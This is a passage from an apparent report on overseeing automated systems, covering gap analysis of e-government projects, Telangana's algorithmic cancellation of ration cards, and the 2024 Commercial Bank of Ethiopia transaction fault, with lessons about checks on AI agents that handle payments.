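Heeks had already described a live project that used gap analysis to reduce its risks. His February 2003 working paper, best known for its failure percentages, is mostly practical advice. It gives a step-by-step guide to finding and addressing the risks of an e-government project, and ends with the case of an Epidemiology Service, which Heeks calls a relative success.

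Unlike the Ethiopian study, that case includes an outcome as well as a diagnosis. "Relative" is a modest claim, and sensible given how many projects Heeks thought had failed. But he devised the model and chose the case to illustrate it. There was also no comparison project at the Epidemiology Service that went ahead without the analysis, so competent managers might have done equally well without the ratings.

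In the teaching questions for the paper, Heeks asks readers who know a public organisation which of his recommendations would be feasible and desirable there. In the Ethiopian city, disciplining officials might have been desirable but not feasible, if the people who had to enforce the discipline were among those who benefited.

### What a rating during the project can reveal

The most obvious advantage of a mid-project rating is that the city can still use it to improve the current project. A review after a failure may help the next project, but by then the money is spent and the staff may have moved on.

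Studying a system while it is still in use can also capture things that people later forget or reinterpret. After a system collapses, the people involved have reasons to blame each other, and the parts that worked get little attention. Lessa and colleagues could record both faster retrieval and the bypassing of the system because both were happening during their study. A later review of an abandoned system might have mentioned only the corruption.

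A mid-project study reduces hindsight bias but does not remove it. Lessa and colleagues did not know how the land project would end, but they had already judged it a partial failure and used the model to explain why. That judgment could have influenced how serious each gap seemed to them.

Any half-installed system has gaps, and some will close without intervention as training continues and equipment arrives. One set of ratings can't show which gaps will persist. A second set six months later could, especially if the same people answered the same questions.

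The ratings are also harder to test when managers use them to change the project. If managers act on a warning that a project is likely to fail and it then succeeds, the warning may have been right and useful, or wrong from the start. To tell which, researchers would need to rate a group of similar offices and give action plans to only some of them.

Other researchers have used the method similarly. Kanya and Good applied it to a community computer centre project in Jigawa State, Nigeria, to assess the project's current situation and whether it would meet its main stakeholders' expectations. *Strategic interventions for bridging the design-reality gap in property conferment rights* (Pandey, 2024) uses it to assess a property rights scheme in Delhi and propose remedies. These studies show that researchers find the method usable in different countries, but they provide little evidence about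 whether the ratings are accurate.

### How far to trust one case

The people who give these ratings have something at stake. A clerk may describe a staffing gap as severe, hoping to get a colleague, and a project manager may describe it as minor because he was responsible for the project. Asking four groups helps, provided the assessor keeps their answers separate. If two groups rate a gap at 2 out of 10 and two rate it at 8, averaging their answers produces a 5 that no group gave.

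The researchers were not complete outsiders either, since Lessa and colleagues list Belachew's affiliation as the Government of Ethiopia. The other two worked at universities. A government post could have helped the team get access, but it could also have made junior officials more careful about what they said. The finding about personal gain is more credible because neither the officials nor a government researcher had an obvious motive to invent it. It is much less certain how often it happened, because people who take bribes rarely report them in interviews.

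*Assessment of e-government projects*, an article on large Indian systems, calls gap analysis useful but inadequate for such complex projects. It recommends also analysing stakeholders on both the demand and supply sides and considering second-order effects. In a land office, the demand side includes both the people who pay for favours and those who lose plots because of those favours. One possible second-order effect of faster record retrieval is that a dishonest official can more quickly find a valuable plot whose holder is absent.

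Masiero (2012), in *Design-intentionality gaps*, makes a narrower objection. She accepts the model for interaction failure, in which people don't use a system as intended, but looks for another explanation of expectation failure, in which a system can't meet a stakeholder group's expectations. Bypassing the land system is an interaction failure, so her objection doesn't apply to it.

The Ethiopian study is good evidence that an office can have both a working system and an unreliable safeguard, since one clear case is enough to show this is possible. A single case is only weak evidence of how common this is, and the study's ratings are too subjective to rank this city against another.

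An office could make its ratings more reliable by attaching a count to each rating. To support its rating of the gap in objectives and values, it could check how many of 50 randomly chosen recent land certificates have a matching entry in the system. If 44 do, the office would need to explain the other six. Repeating the count after a change in procedure would give some indication of whether the change worked.

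## Ration cards in Kerala and Telangana

Officials in the Ethiopian city got around their land system by keeping cases out of it. In Kerala and Telangana, people used the systems that controlled access to subsidised food much as the designers had planned, but eligible families still did not receive the food.

India's Public Distribution System sells rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene to poor households at low prices. The national Food Corporation of India buys the goods, and local ration shops sell each household a fixed amount every month. To buy anything, a household needs a ration card, which proves that it is poor and determines its subsidy. Masiero, who studied the cards in Kerala, writes that a family needed a new one whenever it moved, gained or lost a member, or ran out of pages for the shopkeeper's stamps. In Telangana the card also gives access to other state benefits, and South First's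 *Telangana's ration card saga* (2024) calls it a "golden ticket".

State governments decide who gets a ration card. A 2015 national order also requires them to review their lists and identify ineligible households, the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told parliament. Officials traditionally checked eligibility by visiting homes and inspecting documents.

### Kerala's faster applications

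Before September 2010, families in Kerala applied for ration cards on paper at local supply offices. The applications then went to the Rationing Inspector's office in the state capital, which handled applications from the whole state with limited staff and no clear procedure. In August 2010, an estimated 600,000 applications were waiting.

The Ration Card Management System let people apply for ration cards online, usually at government-run internet centres called Akshaya centres. A state-wide database held applicants' details, and local offices printed the cards. Masiero interviewed 126 people about the food programme and its computerisation between November 2011 and September 2012, including officials, designers and beneficiaries. By then the online process had almost entirely replaced paper, and every Akshaya centre she visited listed ration cards among its most popular services.

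Applicants no longer queued for hours to apply, but they were still disappointed because they waited a long time for the card, often well past the delivery date on their receipt. The designers had computerised the application but done little about the Rationing Inspector's office, where applications got stuck. Guidelines existed for computerising that office too, but staff rarely followed them and barely knew the software.

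Suppose, for illustration, that the office could decide 2,000 applications a day and 2,500 arrived. The backlog would grow by 500 a day whether people applied on paper or online, and it might grow faster if applying became easier. Any improvement that doesn't relieve the bottleneck, in this case how fast the office can decide applications, has the same limit.

A manager could have carefully tracked online applications, receipts and people queuing, seen real progress, and still missed the problem. None of those counts measures how long families waited for a card after applying, which is what they cared about. An office could make the same mistake with an AI agent if a reviewer approved every letter the agent sent but nobody looked at the applications it left unanswered.

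### Where Masiero thinks gaps come from

Under Heeks's model, Kerala's problem would be a gap in objectives and values, because the designers built the system to make applying easier, while families wanted to get their cards faster. Masiero asks why the designers built it that way. She proposes seven kinds of cause, abbreviated ITFOCHI. A researcher turns each into a hypothesis, tests it against the evidence, and works out how the remaining causes led to one another.

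| Kind of cause | Hypothesis for Kerala | Masiero's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | The designers didn't know where applications got stuck | Unlikely, since they worked closely with the department that ran the office |
| Technological | They lacked the tools to automate the office | Unlikely, since less technologically advanced states already had similar software |
| Financial | The state couldn't afford it | Unlikely, since it would have cost no more than other systems the state bought |
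| Organisational | Politicians preferred a change that voters could see | Supported by the launch a few months before the 2011 state election |
| Cultural | People expected to deal with the government directly | Supported |
| Historical | Left-wing politics and civic movements had created that expectation | Supported |
| Institutional | Office staff resisted new practices | Present, but mostly a reflection of the other conditions |

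Her explanation combines the three supported causes. Kerala's history of civic activism led citizens to expect direct contact with the government, so visible services became politically valuable, especially before an election. The state therefore improved the application but neglected the office behind it.

Masiero convincingly rules out money and technology as explanations. Her political explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing and context. She associates the system with the United Democratic Front, the coalition in power during her fieldwork, but the rival Left Democratic Front had launched it before the United Democratic Front took office after the 2011 election. This doesn't weaken her argument much, because any government facing an election would have had the same motive.

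The model also does not include staff numbers separately. Masiero mentions the office's limited staff and says that they had received no IT training, but she treats their lack of enthusiasm as a minor, institutional factor. Software could have helped them find records faster, but if the delay came from having too few people to make decisions, the queue might have remained after computerisation.

Masiero calls the result an expectation failure. The practical advice is to ask what each group expects and measure that. By the time Masiero wrote, Kerala was replacing the system with biometric identification of cardholders, which would not by itself speed up the Rationing Inspector's office either.

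### How Samagra Vedika links records

Telangana computerised the judgement about who was eligible. Its system, Samagra Vedika, combines records from up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. A private company, Posidex Technologies, built it for the Hyderabad police in 2016. The state tried it on food cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera.

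To get a food card in Telangana, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees (about $1,800) a year in a rural area or 200,000 in a city. It must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job. Samagra Vedika searches the databases for anything that breaks these rules and, if it finds a close enough match, tags the applicant as ineligible.

It is hard to tell which records belong to the same person, because one database may spell a name differently from another or record an old address. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual technique, entity resolution, in three stages. The software first cleans the data and groups records that could match, to avoid comparing every pair. It then scores the similarity of each pair within a group, using details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. Finally, it clusters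 the records that seem to describe one person.

Somebody has to choose the threshold score at which two records count as a match. With a low threshold, the software will link a poor man to a stranger's car, and with a high one it will miss some cars that applicants own. No threshold removes both errors as long as the records are ambiguous. Amnesty argues that governments have a reason to set the threshold low, because they need to find enough ineligible people to justify the cost of the system. In its presentation to the World Bank, Telangana's IT department began with the money saved and mentioned false accusations only much later.

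Amnesty doesn't know what threshold Telangana uses. It spent a year trying to audit the technology by running invented records through EntityMatch, the general Posidex product that Samagra Vedika is built on, but could not afford access to the software. The state refused to release the source code, saying Posidex had rights over it.

Samagra Vedika is much simpler than an AI agent because it only produces a judgement about a household. But an agent processing benefit applications would need to make the same kind of match, and could act on a wrong one within seconds.

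### A widow and someone else's car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Her family had a card for households below the poverty line, issued in 2006, which let them buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, compared with a market price of about 40 rupees.

The state cancelled her card in 2016. Officials held her renewal application for four years and rejected it in 2021 because her household supposedly owned a car. Samagra Vedika had matched her husband Syed Ali, who pulled a rickshaw, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The investigation gives no reason for the original cancellation, so the wrong match may not explain it.

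The state's procedure included a human check that should have caught this. Officials still had to verify applications physically and look at Samagra Vedika's result before deciding. They could either follow the result or give reasons and evidence for going against it. Bee told the reporters that nobody visited her home.

Bee found the car's registration number and its real owner with help from ASEEM, a local non-profit. Officials agreed that the match was wrong but then said her family's income was too high, although according to the investigation it was not. She still had no card in January 2024, more than seven years after losing hers.

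Officials could accept the computer's result without further evidence, but to reject it they had to collect evidence and write a justification. This rule increased the risk of automation bias, which would exist even if both choices took the same effort. Officials would have had less reason to accept the result if cancelling a card had also required evidence, such as a signed note from a home visit.

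*How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part II)* (Tapasya, 2024) describes interviews with officials in three states, including Telangana. The officials followed the decision shown on their screens without cross-checking it, and looked again only if someone filed a grievance. Local officials told Tapasya that benefits stopped at the state level once the algorithm found a person ineligible. Local officials may therefore have checked a decision only after it had taken effect.

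Some officials told The Reporters' Collective, the newsroom Tapasya reported for, that people lie and hide their wealth, and that the algorithm finds it. This belief makes contrary evidence easy to dismiss, because an official who holds it can see a family living in three crowded rooms and still conclude that it is hiding a car. Reviewers need to know how the system goes wrong. An official who had seen a dozen false matches would probably have taken Bee's evidence more seriously.

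### Counting the mistakes

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these cancellations and rejections, because the state began using it for food cards only in 2016. Some of the cancelled cards were presumably duplicates or belonged to people who had died or moved away.

The share of all cards that the state cancelled is also uncertain. Telangana had 8.973 million cards when it became a state in 2014, according to the minister quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana*, so the 1.86 million cancelled cards would be about a fifth. He also said that the previous government had added only 49,000 cards in ten years. Those cancellations and additions would have left roughly 7.2 million cards, but figures in South First (2025) imply about 9 million before a new round of cards in July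 2025. The state may have restored or replaced many cancelled cards, or the 49,000 may be a net increase.

S. Q. Masood, an activist with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in court. The state's High Court dismissed his case because the pandemic lockdown had ended. He appealed, and in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India told the state to conduct field verification of all cards cancelled under central government directives from 2016. The petition put the number at 1.9 million. Deccan Herald reports 2.1 million and says the state used 17 criteria. The court also ordered the state's most senior civil servant to explain what field verification, if any, the state had done before cancelling the cards.

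By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification, equal to about a quarter of the 1.9 million cards. It had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471. Pulitzer Center concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected.

The 7.5% is the share of processed applications that the state approved, and the error rate for Samagra Vedika or for all 1.9 million cancellations could be well above or below that. People who knew they were ineligible had less reason to apply, which would make the approval rate higher than the error rate. But the approval rate leaves out eligible people who never heard about the process, had moved or had given up, and the state may have wrongly rejected some applicants again. A family's income could also have changed since the cancellation.

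The count of 15,471 is more useful because, even if a few thousand of those families became eligible only later, the state had taken food from many thousands of households that qualified. Telangana's cards now cover 3.2 people on average, so 15,471 cards would cover roughly 50,000 people. If the state approved the remaining applications at the same rate, the total would be about 37,000 cards.

The figure can vary widely between states. In Haryana, the chief minister admitted that 44,050 (70%) of the 63,353 pensioners removed through a family database were eligible, according to The Reporters' Collective. This percentage covers everyone removed, not only those who applied for a review. It can't be used to estimate Telangana's rate because Haryana used a different system, which had listed living people as dead.

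### The state's defence

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, said that in-person verification had depended on officials' discretion, been opaque and led to corruption. He called Samagra Vedika transparent and accountable, and said departments had tested it on samples in various places and found it very accurate.

An official who can overrule the computer on his own word can sell that decision, just as the Ethiopian officials could sell favours outside the land system. It is therefore sensible to require reasons and evidence for an override. But the risk of corruption doesn't justify cancelling a card without evidence, and the state could have demanded a written reason for cancellations as well as overrides.

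The accuracy claims are harder to assess because the state has not published the tests. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan said the system filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, up from 84%. That figure doesn't show how many eligible applicants the system rejected, and a system that rejected everybody would score 100%. The state had also said that fewer than 5% of cases involved a house or vehicle tagged to the wrong person, and that it had corrected most of those errors. If "cases" meant cancelled cards, the errors could still have affected nearly 95,000 of the 1.9 million.

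Ranjan also said that the investigation had highlighted a single wrongly excluded applicant and that officials personally verified such cases. The reporters had confirmed three, out of about ten in Masood's petition. One was Maher Bee, whose application the state rejected because her family supposedly owned a four-wheeled vehicle, though her husband is paralysed in one leg and cannot drive. By then, the state's own re-verification had produced 15,471 approvals.

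### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Telangana was still using the same technology for new applications in January 2024. Deccan Chronicle reported that in 2025 officials checked new applications at ward level and through field surveys before approving them. It is unclear whether Samagra Vedika was still part of the process.

In May 2025 the central government flagged 96,240 cards in Telangana as suspect. The state's minister for civil supplies told district officials to prioritize checking cards in person, according to UNI's *Telangana Minister directs officials to deactivate fraudulent ration cards* (2025). This is closer to what the Supreme Court had wanted, because a computer flag led to a visit before the state removed anyone. Checking 96,240 cards is also a far smaller job than checking 1.9 million.

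By July 2026 the state had 10,542,188 cards covering 33,996,239 people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). Cardholders had until the end of that month to complete an electronic identity check. The check can find people who have died or are listed twice, but it also creates another way for eligible people to lose food. IDR describes a farmer in the state of Jharkhand who was turned away by the shopkeeper when he came for the check. Someone had linked his identity number to his wife's card without his knowledge.

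Pressure to remove people from the ration rolls is growing again. Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu news outlet, reported that in November 2026 the central government was preparing to remove ineligible cardholders nationwide, after a study found that car owners and government employees were receiving free rations. Samagra Vedika's error in Bee's case was also about car ownership.

### Why wrongful exclusions stay hidden

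An audit of current cardholders can catch families that wrongly receive food, for example when an auditor visits a randomly chosen home and finds a car that makes the family ineligible. But it will miss families that wrongly lost their cards, because they are no longer on the register.

The mistake doesn't show up in the accounts either, because a poor family's cancelled ration looks like a saving, while a payment to a rich family is a loss that someone might eventually notice. Telangana at first described everyone it had removed as fraudulent and counted the money saved as a success. Posidex also advertises how much money its product can save a state.

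That leaves the family to report the error. It has to learn that the card is gone, possibly from a shopkeeper, and find out why. Then someone has to travel to an office, perhaps losing a day's wages, and prove that the family does not own something. Suppose 70% of wrongly excluded families learn the reason, 60% of those travel to the office, and half of those persist until a decision. Only 21% would get a decision, and an office that judged its accuracy by successful complaints would miss at least 79% of its mistakes.

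Even a two-year investigation struggled to find the total. Tapasya obtained lists of thousands of excluded people, but they didn't show which exclusions were wrong, so she went door to door. Shrivastava (2024), in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)*, says the reporters eventually derived the figures from jumbled data presented in court and in the state assembly. The ministry has told parliament that it has no data on how many cards states cancelled because of the electronic identity check.

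### Notice, visits and appeals

An office with too few reviewers can ask the people affected to do some of the checking, since they know whether they own a car. The table compares the staff time needed for 10,000 proposed cancellations. The numbers are assumptions chosen to show the differences.

| Safeguard | Cases that need staff | Time per case | Total staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, with a desk check of each objection | 2,000 | 15 minutes | 500 hours |
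| Notice, with a desk check and visit for each objection | 2,000 | 45 minutes | 1,500 hours |
| Visit to every household | 10,000 | 30 minutes | 5,000 hours |
| Appeal after cancellation | 500 | 3 hours | 1,500 hours |

Notifying cardholders before cancelling their cards probably does the most good for the effort it takes. Masood complained in the petition that the state had given cardholders no chance to be heard, and Chowdhury (2022), in *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*, reports that the judges objected to cancelling cards before verification. A useful notice would include the exact record behind the decision. If Bee had received the car's registration number in 2016 or 2021, she could have disputed the record without having to track the number down.

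But notices fail in some of the same cases as record matching. An old address that causes a matching error will also send the letter to the wrong house, and some recipients can't read it. The ration shop is a better place to deliver a notice, because families go there every month. The office also has to decide what to do when a family doesn't reply. If it cancels the card, the notice protects mainly people who can read, travel and argue. Continuing the rations until someone has visited would protect the others, but it would require more visits and give some food to ineligible families.

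Field visits find errors that don't show up in any database, but they take a lot of time. At half an hour each, visiting all 1.9 million households would take 950,000 hours, or more than 600 officials working six hours a day for a year. Telangana processed 205,734 applications in roughly three months. At the same pace, that would have taken about 260 officials doing nothing else, so either the state used a lot of people or many of the checks were brief.

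A small office could still visit 200 randomly chosen households from its list of cancelled cards, which would take about 100 hours. If 30 turned out to be eligible, the office could estimate that between about 10% and 21% of its cancellations were wrong, and stop before wrongly cancelling more. The visits would correct few individual cases, but they would measure the error rate, which complaints can't do. The sample should also include households whose cards the office plans to cancel, and someone other than the original official should make the visits.

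In the table, appeals appear to take as little office work as notice with visits, but only because most wrongly excluded families would never appeal. The burden shifts to the families, who go without food while they wait. Appeals also favour people with help, though even Bee, who had ASEEM and a lawyer, spent years without success.

An appeal works as oversight only if the person who hears it can restore the benefit. Masood said that local officials used to give people answers but now didn't know. In November 2023 the High Court found Maher Bee eligible, but only for a card when the state next issued new ones. She still had to buy rice at about three times the subsidised price. South First's *Consider income declaration, not certificate for new ration cards* reports that activists later asked the state for a formal appeal against wrongful rejections and for monitoring committees that included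 civil society groups.

When an appeal uncovers an error, the office also has to look for other cases of it. Once officials accepted that Syed Ali was not Syed Hyder Ali, they could have searched for other families who had lost cards over a partly matching name. That search might have taken a few hours and could have helped people who did not know they could appeal.

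## Core banking systems and errors that run overnight

Telangana's rules required an official to look at each case before the state refused a food card. Banks process far too many ordinary transactions for employees to check each one. When a customer in Addis Ababa withdraws 500 birr from a cash machine at midnight, software approves the withdrawal and updates the balance without an employee seeing it.

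That software is the core banking system. Gebeyehu's (2019) master's project at Addis Ababa University, *Assessment of Project Implementation Challenges and Conceivable Means of Resolution in Replacing*, describes it as the applications that post transactions, keep deposit and loan accounts and clear payments. All the bank's branches use it through a central data centre. When a customer withdraws cash, the system typically finds the account, checks that the balance covers the amount, signals the machine to pay out the cash and deducts the amount from the account.

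A core banking system follows fixed rules and can't choose its next step the way an AI agent can. But it runs at all hours without waiting for approval, so an error can repeat thousands of times before anyone arrives at work.

### The fault of March 2024

The state-owned Commercial Bank of Ethiopia is the country's largest bank, with more than 38 million account holders. On the night of Friday 15 March 2024, its customers found they could withdraw or transfer more money than they had. The bank had installed a system upgrade hours earlier, according to Addis Standard, and said there had been no cyberattack. The central bank attributed the disruption to regular updates and inspections, in a statement carried by FBC's *Central bank says disruption of CBE digital banking service occurred due to* (2024).

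Addis Fortune's *Bankers Association Urges Responsible Action* (2024) says the update made the system process credits without the matching debits. Abe Sano, the bank's president, said on 26 March that the system had been reversing transactions, allAfrica reported. Both descriptions could refer to the same fault. Suppose a student sends 1,000 birr, their whole balance, to their own account at another bank. The system deducts the money and the other bank credits it, but then the system reverses the deduction as if the transfer had failed. The student now has 1,000 birr at each bank and can repeat the transfer. This sequence is a guess, and the bank was still investigating when Abe spoke.

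The early figures were very different from those the bank gave later.

| | Early reports | Bank's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken | 2.4 billion birr (about $42 million) | 801.4 million birr (about $14 million) |
| Customers involved | About 66,000 | 25,761 |
| Transactions | 490,000, including legitimate ones | 238,000 improper ones |
| Largest single amount | 186,000 birr | 304,000 birr |
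| Duration | Around midnight to dawn | 9:38 pm to 2:45 am |

The day after the fault began, Gebre (2024) attributed the 2.4 billion birr figure to unnamed industry sources. Most of the later figures come from Abe's press conference, reported in Shega's *The Commercial Bank of Ethiopia Heist in Figures* (2024). The bank had an interest in reporting a small total, but its figures are more detailed than the early ones and mostly consistent with each other.

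These figures work out to about 775 improper transactions a minute for just over five hours. If all 490,000 transactions fell within that time, the bank would have needed about 270 reviewers working without a break to approve them at ten seconds each. No bank could staff that every night, so approving transactions individually was never a realistic safeguard.

### How the banks noticed

In *Commercial bank glitch lets customers withdraw millions*, a BBC report reposted by MyJoyOnline, a Jimma University student said friends told him about the fault at around 1 am. By then it had been running for more than three hours. Word spread through messaging apps and phone calls, and long lines formed at campus cash machines.

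An executive at Nib Bank told Gebre that staff at EthSwitch, which runs the network linking Ethiopia's banks, identified the fault and circulated a list of suspect accounts. The president of Berhan Bank said the Commercial Bank itself had sent a list. It is therefore unclear who noticed the fault first, or when.

EthSwitch was well placed to notice the problem because it could see transfers between banks without relying on the Commercial Bank's balances. An office whose AI agent makes payments would need a similar outside record, as the Ethiopian land office did.

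The president of Oromia Bank told Gebre that cash machines are less able than staffed branches to detect irregularities. The accounts involved averaged nine improper transactions each that night. A teller might well have questioned a student who came back for the fourth time.

Complaints are a poor way to detect errors that benefit the people who see them. These customers were gaining money, so they had a reason to keep quiet and tell only their friends. If the update had deducted money twice, customers would have started calling to complain within minutes.

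### Stopping the transactions

The bank took several hours to freeze transactions, according to MyJoyOnline. It then shut down almost everything, and Addis Standard reports that its branches and digital services were unavailable until late Saturday afternoon, more than twelve hours after the fault ended. Other banks received alerts to halt all their digital transactions, and their customers could not use cash machines or mobile transfers for several hours. In Gebre's account, three customers at one fuel station struggled because they could not use their Commercial Bank accounts or the fuel payment app that depends on the bank.

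A complete stop was reasonable that night because almost half of the transactions were improper and the bank couldn't yet tell which ones. But a bank with narrower controls could stop cash machines and outgoing transfers while still accepting deposits. Similarly, an office should be able to stop an agent's payments without closing the register that its clerks need to serve people at the counter.

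Someone with the authority to use the control also has to be on duty. A junior technician who was unsure what was wrong would have good reason to call a superior before closing the country's largest bank on a Friday night. At the average rate that night, each ten minutes of delay cost about 26 million birr. An institution can shorten this delay by deciding in advance what the night shift may stop without asking.

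Addis Insight's *Commercial Bank of Ethiopia to Temporarily Suspend Several Services for Scheduled System* (2025) reports that, for a later upgrade in September 2025, the bank planned to take cash machines, apps and core banking offline for twelve and a half hours, leaving only its mobile money service running. A closure keeps customers out while staff change the system. But the 2024 withdrawals began hours after the upgrade, so a closure helps only if staff find the faults before reopening.

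### Getting the money back

The bank had recovered 99.13% of the money by June 2024, according to APA News' *Ethiopian bank recovers 99.13% of money illegally withdrawn during system failure* (2024), but reversal was harder than that figure makes it look.

Within a day, the bank had recovered 44.6 million birr from 10,727 customers who still had enough in their accounts to cover what they had taken. They were about 42% of the customers involved but had taken only 5.6% of the money, about 4,200 birr each on average. The other 15,000 or so had taken about 50,000 birr each and no longer had enough to cover it. The next day the bank recovered another 205.8 million birr from them, presumably by taking what was left in their accounts.

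The bank had to persuade people to return much of the rest. Of the 15,008 people, 9,281 voluntarily repaid everything, 5,160 repaid part, and 567 still owed a total of 9.8 million birr on 26 March. Bank employees collected money on a university campus, and the bank contacted some students' parents. It promised not to press charges against people who repaid and threatened legal action against those who didn't. It also asked other banks to freeze transferred money, and expected to recover 118 million birr that way.

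By 26 March the bank had recovered 623 million birr (78%), according to Shega. allAfrica gives 662.9 million, which doesn't fit the 78% or the 178 million outstanding in the same article.

The bank also published the names and photographs of customers who had allegedly not repaid. *Rights groups urge Commercial Bank of Ethiopia to halt public shaming campaign* (JURIST, 2024) reports that two rights groups, Access Now and the Center for Advancement of Rights and Democracy, called on the bank to stop. The bank removed the posts in June, after most of the people in them had paid. Unlike an error in an account balance, the publication couldn't be fully reversed, because the bank couldn't delete other people's copies of the photographs.

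### Who understands a new system

Two student theses give some idea of how well prepared Ethiopian financial institutions are to check a new core banking system. Neither is about the Commercial Bank, so they can't explain the fault there.

Gebeyehu studied Wegagen Bank, a private bank that moved all of its 239 branches to new software within two months, at a cost of more than 200 million birr. He sent questionnaires to all 32 people who worked in the project office or on data cleaning and migration in the branches, and 28 replied. Sixteen of them (57%) had never worked on a core banking project before.

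Respondents rated how far the bank had faced each challenge, from 1 (no extent) to 5 (very great extent). Moving the old data scored highest (4.14), followed by understanding how the new system worked (3.82). The second challenge matters most for oversight, because people who don't know what a system should do can't easily tell when it goes wrong. Respondents also rated training highly, both as a human resources issue (4.11) and as a way of overcoming the challenges (3.82).

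Dependence on the vendor seems to have caused little trouble during installation. The vendor's capabilities scored 2.07 as a challenge, and good cooperation with the companies installing the system scored 3.68 as a help. The scores don't cover later operation, and a bank could still find two years later that none of its own staff can diagnose a fault at night.

Extensive testing scored 1.86 as a way of overcoming the challenges, the third lowest of 19 items. This could mean that the bank tested little, or that it tested a lot and the staff didn't think it helped, but we can't tell which from the questionnaire.

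There are other reasons to be cautious about the scores. Gebeyehu takes one result to show that the team knew enough about the new software, then concludes in the next chapter that it didn't. The standard deviation given for one item is 3.74, which is impossible on a five-point scale and is probably a typing error. The respondents were also rating their own project. The figure for previous experience is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

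The other thesis, *Core Banking System Selection and Implementation Framework in Ethiopia* (Tafesse, 2020), is a case study of Oromia Credit and Saving Share Company (OCSSCO), a microfinance institution. Tafesse interviewed 17 people, including managers, vendors and outside consultants. He lists a competent project team, management support and risk management among the factors in success, and vendors among the sources of difficulty. His steps for introducing a system include user and integration testing before launch.

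Tafesse used the interviews to build a framework that runs from choosing a system to evaluating and improving it after launch. A focus group found the framework relevant, but that doesn't show that institutions using it have fewer faults. Still, a small institution could adopt his order of steps cheaply. A test transfer that checked both accounts would have had a good chance of finding the missing debit in the Ethiopian case, if the fault was already present when staff ran the test.

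Gap analysis is another way to look for such weaknesses. *Explaining ERP Failure in Developing Countries*, by Hawari and Heeks, is a close published example for a transaction system. It covers a Jordanian manufacturer that installed enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which typically handles a company's purchasing, stock and accounts in one system. Hawari and Heeks assessed the company before and during the installation and called the result a partial failure. They blamed it on large gaps between the system's design and the company's reality, and on the company's inability to close them during the installation.

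This rating of the Commercial Bank is rough because it is based on news reports, and neither the bank nor Hawari and Heeks made it. The gap in information looks small, since the bank could identify the accounts and amounts within days. The gap in processes looks large, since a fault lasted five hours in a system that moves money all night. Staffing can't be rated without knowing who was on duty and what they could see.

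### Controls that need few reviewers

A transaction limit caps what the system may do without a person, and can apply to one payment, one account or the whole system. If the Commercial Bank had limited each account to 10,000 birr that night, customers could have taken at most about 258 million birr from the same 25,761 accounts, less than a third of the actual amount. Customers who needed more would have had to wait for a branch to open.

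It's safer, though, to base the daily withdrawal limit on a separate count of the notes that leave the machine. If the software reverses withdrawals and also subtracts them from the customer's total for the day, the customer never reaches the limit.

A limit on the whole system needs even less staff time. If the bank's software had been set to stop outgoing payments whenever they ran 50 million birr above the normal level for that hour, it would have stopped them after about 19 minutes at the night's average rate. It might have taken longer if the withdrawals started slowly, but the loss would still have been close to 50 million birr. But such a limit can cause false alarms, such as on the evening before a holiday, when many people withdraw cash. The bank would need someone to check the alarm and restart the service.

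Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree. In a bank's books, every credit should have a matching debit. A computer can check every entry and send staff only the mismatches, so two people can oversee a very large number of transactions on a normal day. For the student with 1,000 birr, the network's record would show money leaving the bank, while the bank's own ledger would show an unchanged balance.

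Many institutions reconcile once a day. This helps them work out who owes what, but a check the next morning would have come after this fault had ended. A check every 15 minutes could have caught the fault before 10 pm if it had stopped payments automatically or raised an alarm that someone would answer.

Reconciliation finds records that disagree, so it misses a wrong decision if every record of it matches. If an agent misreads an application and pays the wrong family, the payment file and the bank statement will still match. Reconciliation would also miss the rejection of Bismillah Bee's application in Telangana if every database recorded it. An office therefore still needs people to check a sample of the decisions for mistakes.

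Separation of duties means that no one can complete a risky action alone. For example, one employee enters a payment and another approves it, or one team writes a software change and another puts it into use. This slows a small office somewhat but may not require more staff, because two clerks can approve each other's work.

The Commercial Bank's experience in 2025 shows why this control matters and how it can fail. In May, the bank said its internal controls had stopped an attempted theft within minutes and nobody had withdrawn any money, according to allAfrica's *CBE Denies Media Report of 7 Billion Birr Theft*. In July, prosecutors charged 14 people over alleged transfers of 7.735 billion birr, more than nine times the amount taken in the 2024 fault. Addis Standard's *Two Ethiopian Intelligence Officers Among 14 Charged in 7.7 Billion Birr Commercial* reports that the defendants allegedly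 used one branch's access permissions to move money out of three internal accounts.

The two versions of events can both be true if the money reached other accounts but the bank blocked it before anyone could withdraw it. If the charges are right, one branch's permissions were enough to move billions. The accused include three bank employees from more than one office, and separating duties does little when the people involved are cooperating. A limit on how much any branch can move would still work, as long as none of those people could raise it.

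An AI agent that prepares payments shouldn't have permission to approve them or change its own payment limit. Having a second agent approve them is a weaker check if both rely on the same model and records, because they may make the same mistake.

### What a bank can reverse and an agent may not

The Commercial Bank recovered its money under unusually good conditions. It knew how much each customer had taken, had a legal claim to it, and could ask other banks to freeze money that had been transferred out. All the improper transactions also came from one fault, so staff could look for the same pattern in every account.

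An agent may misunderstand different applications in different ways. Finding one wrong refusal then doesn't identify the others, so someone has to reread every file. The agent may also do things that a correcting ledger entry can't reverse. If it sends a medical record to the wrong address, the office can't make people forget what they read, and paying someone a month late doesn't undo the harm of going without food.

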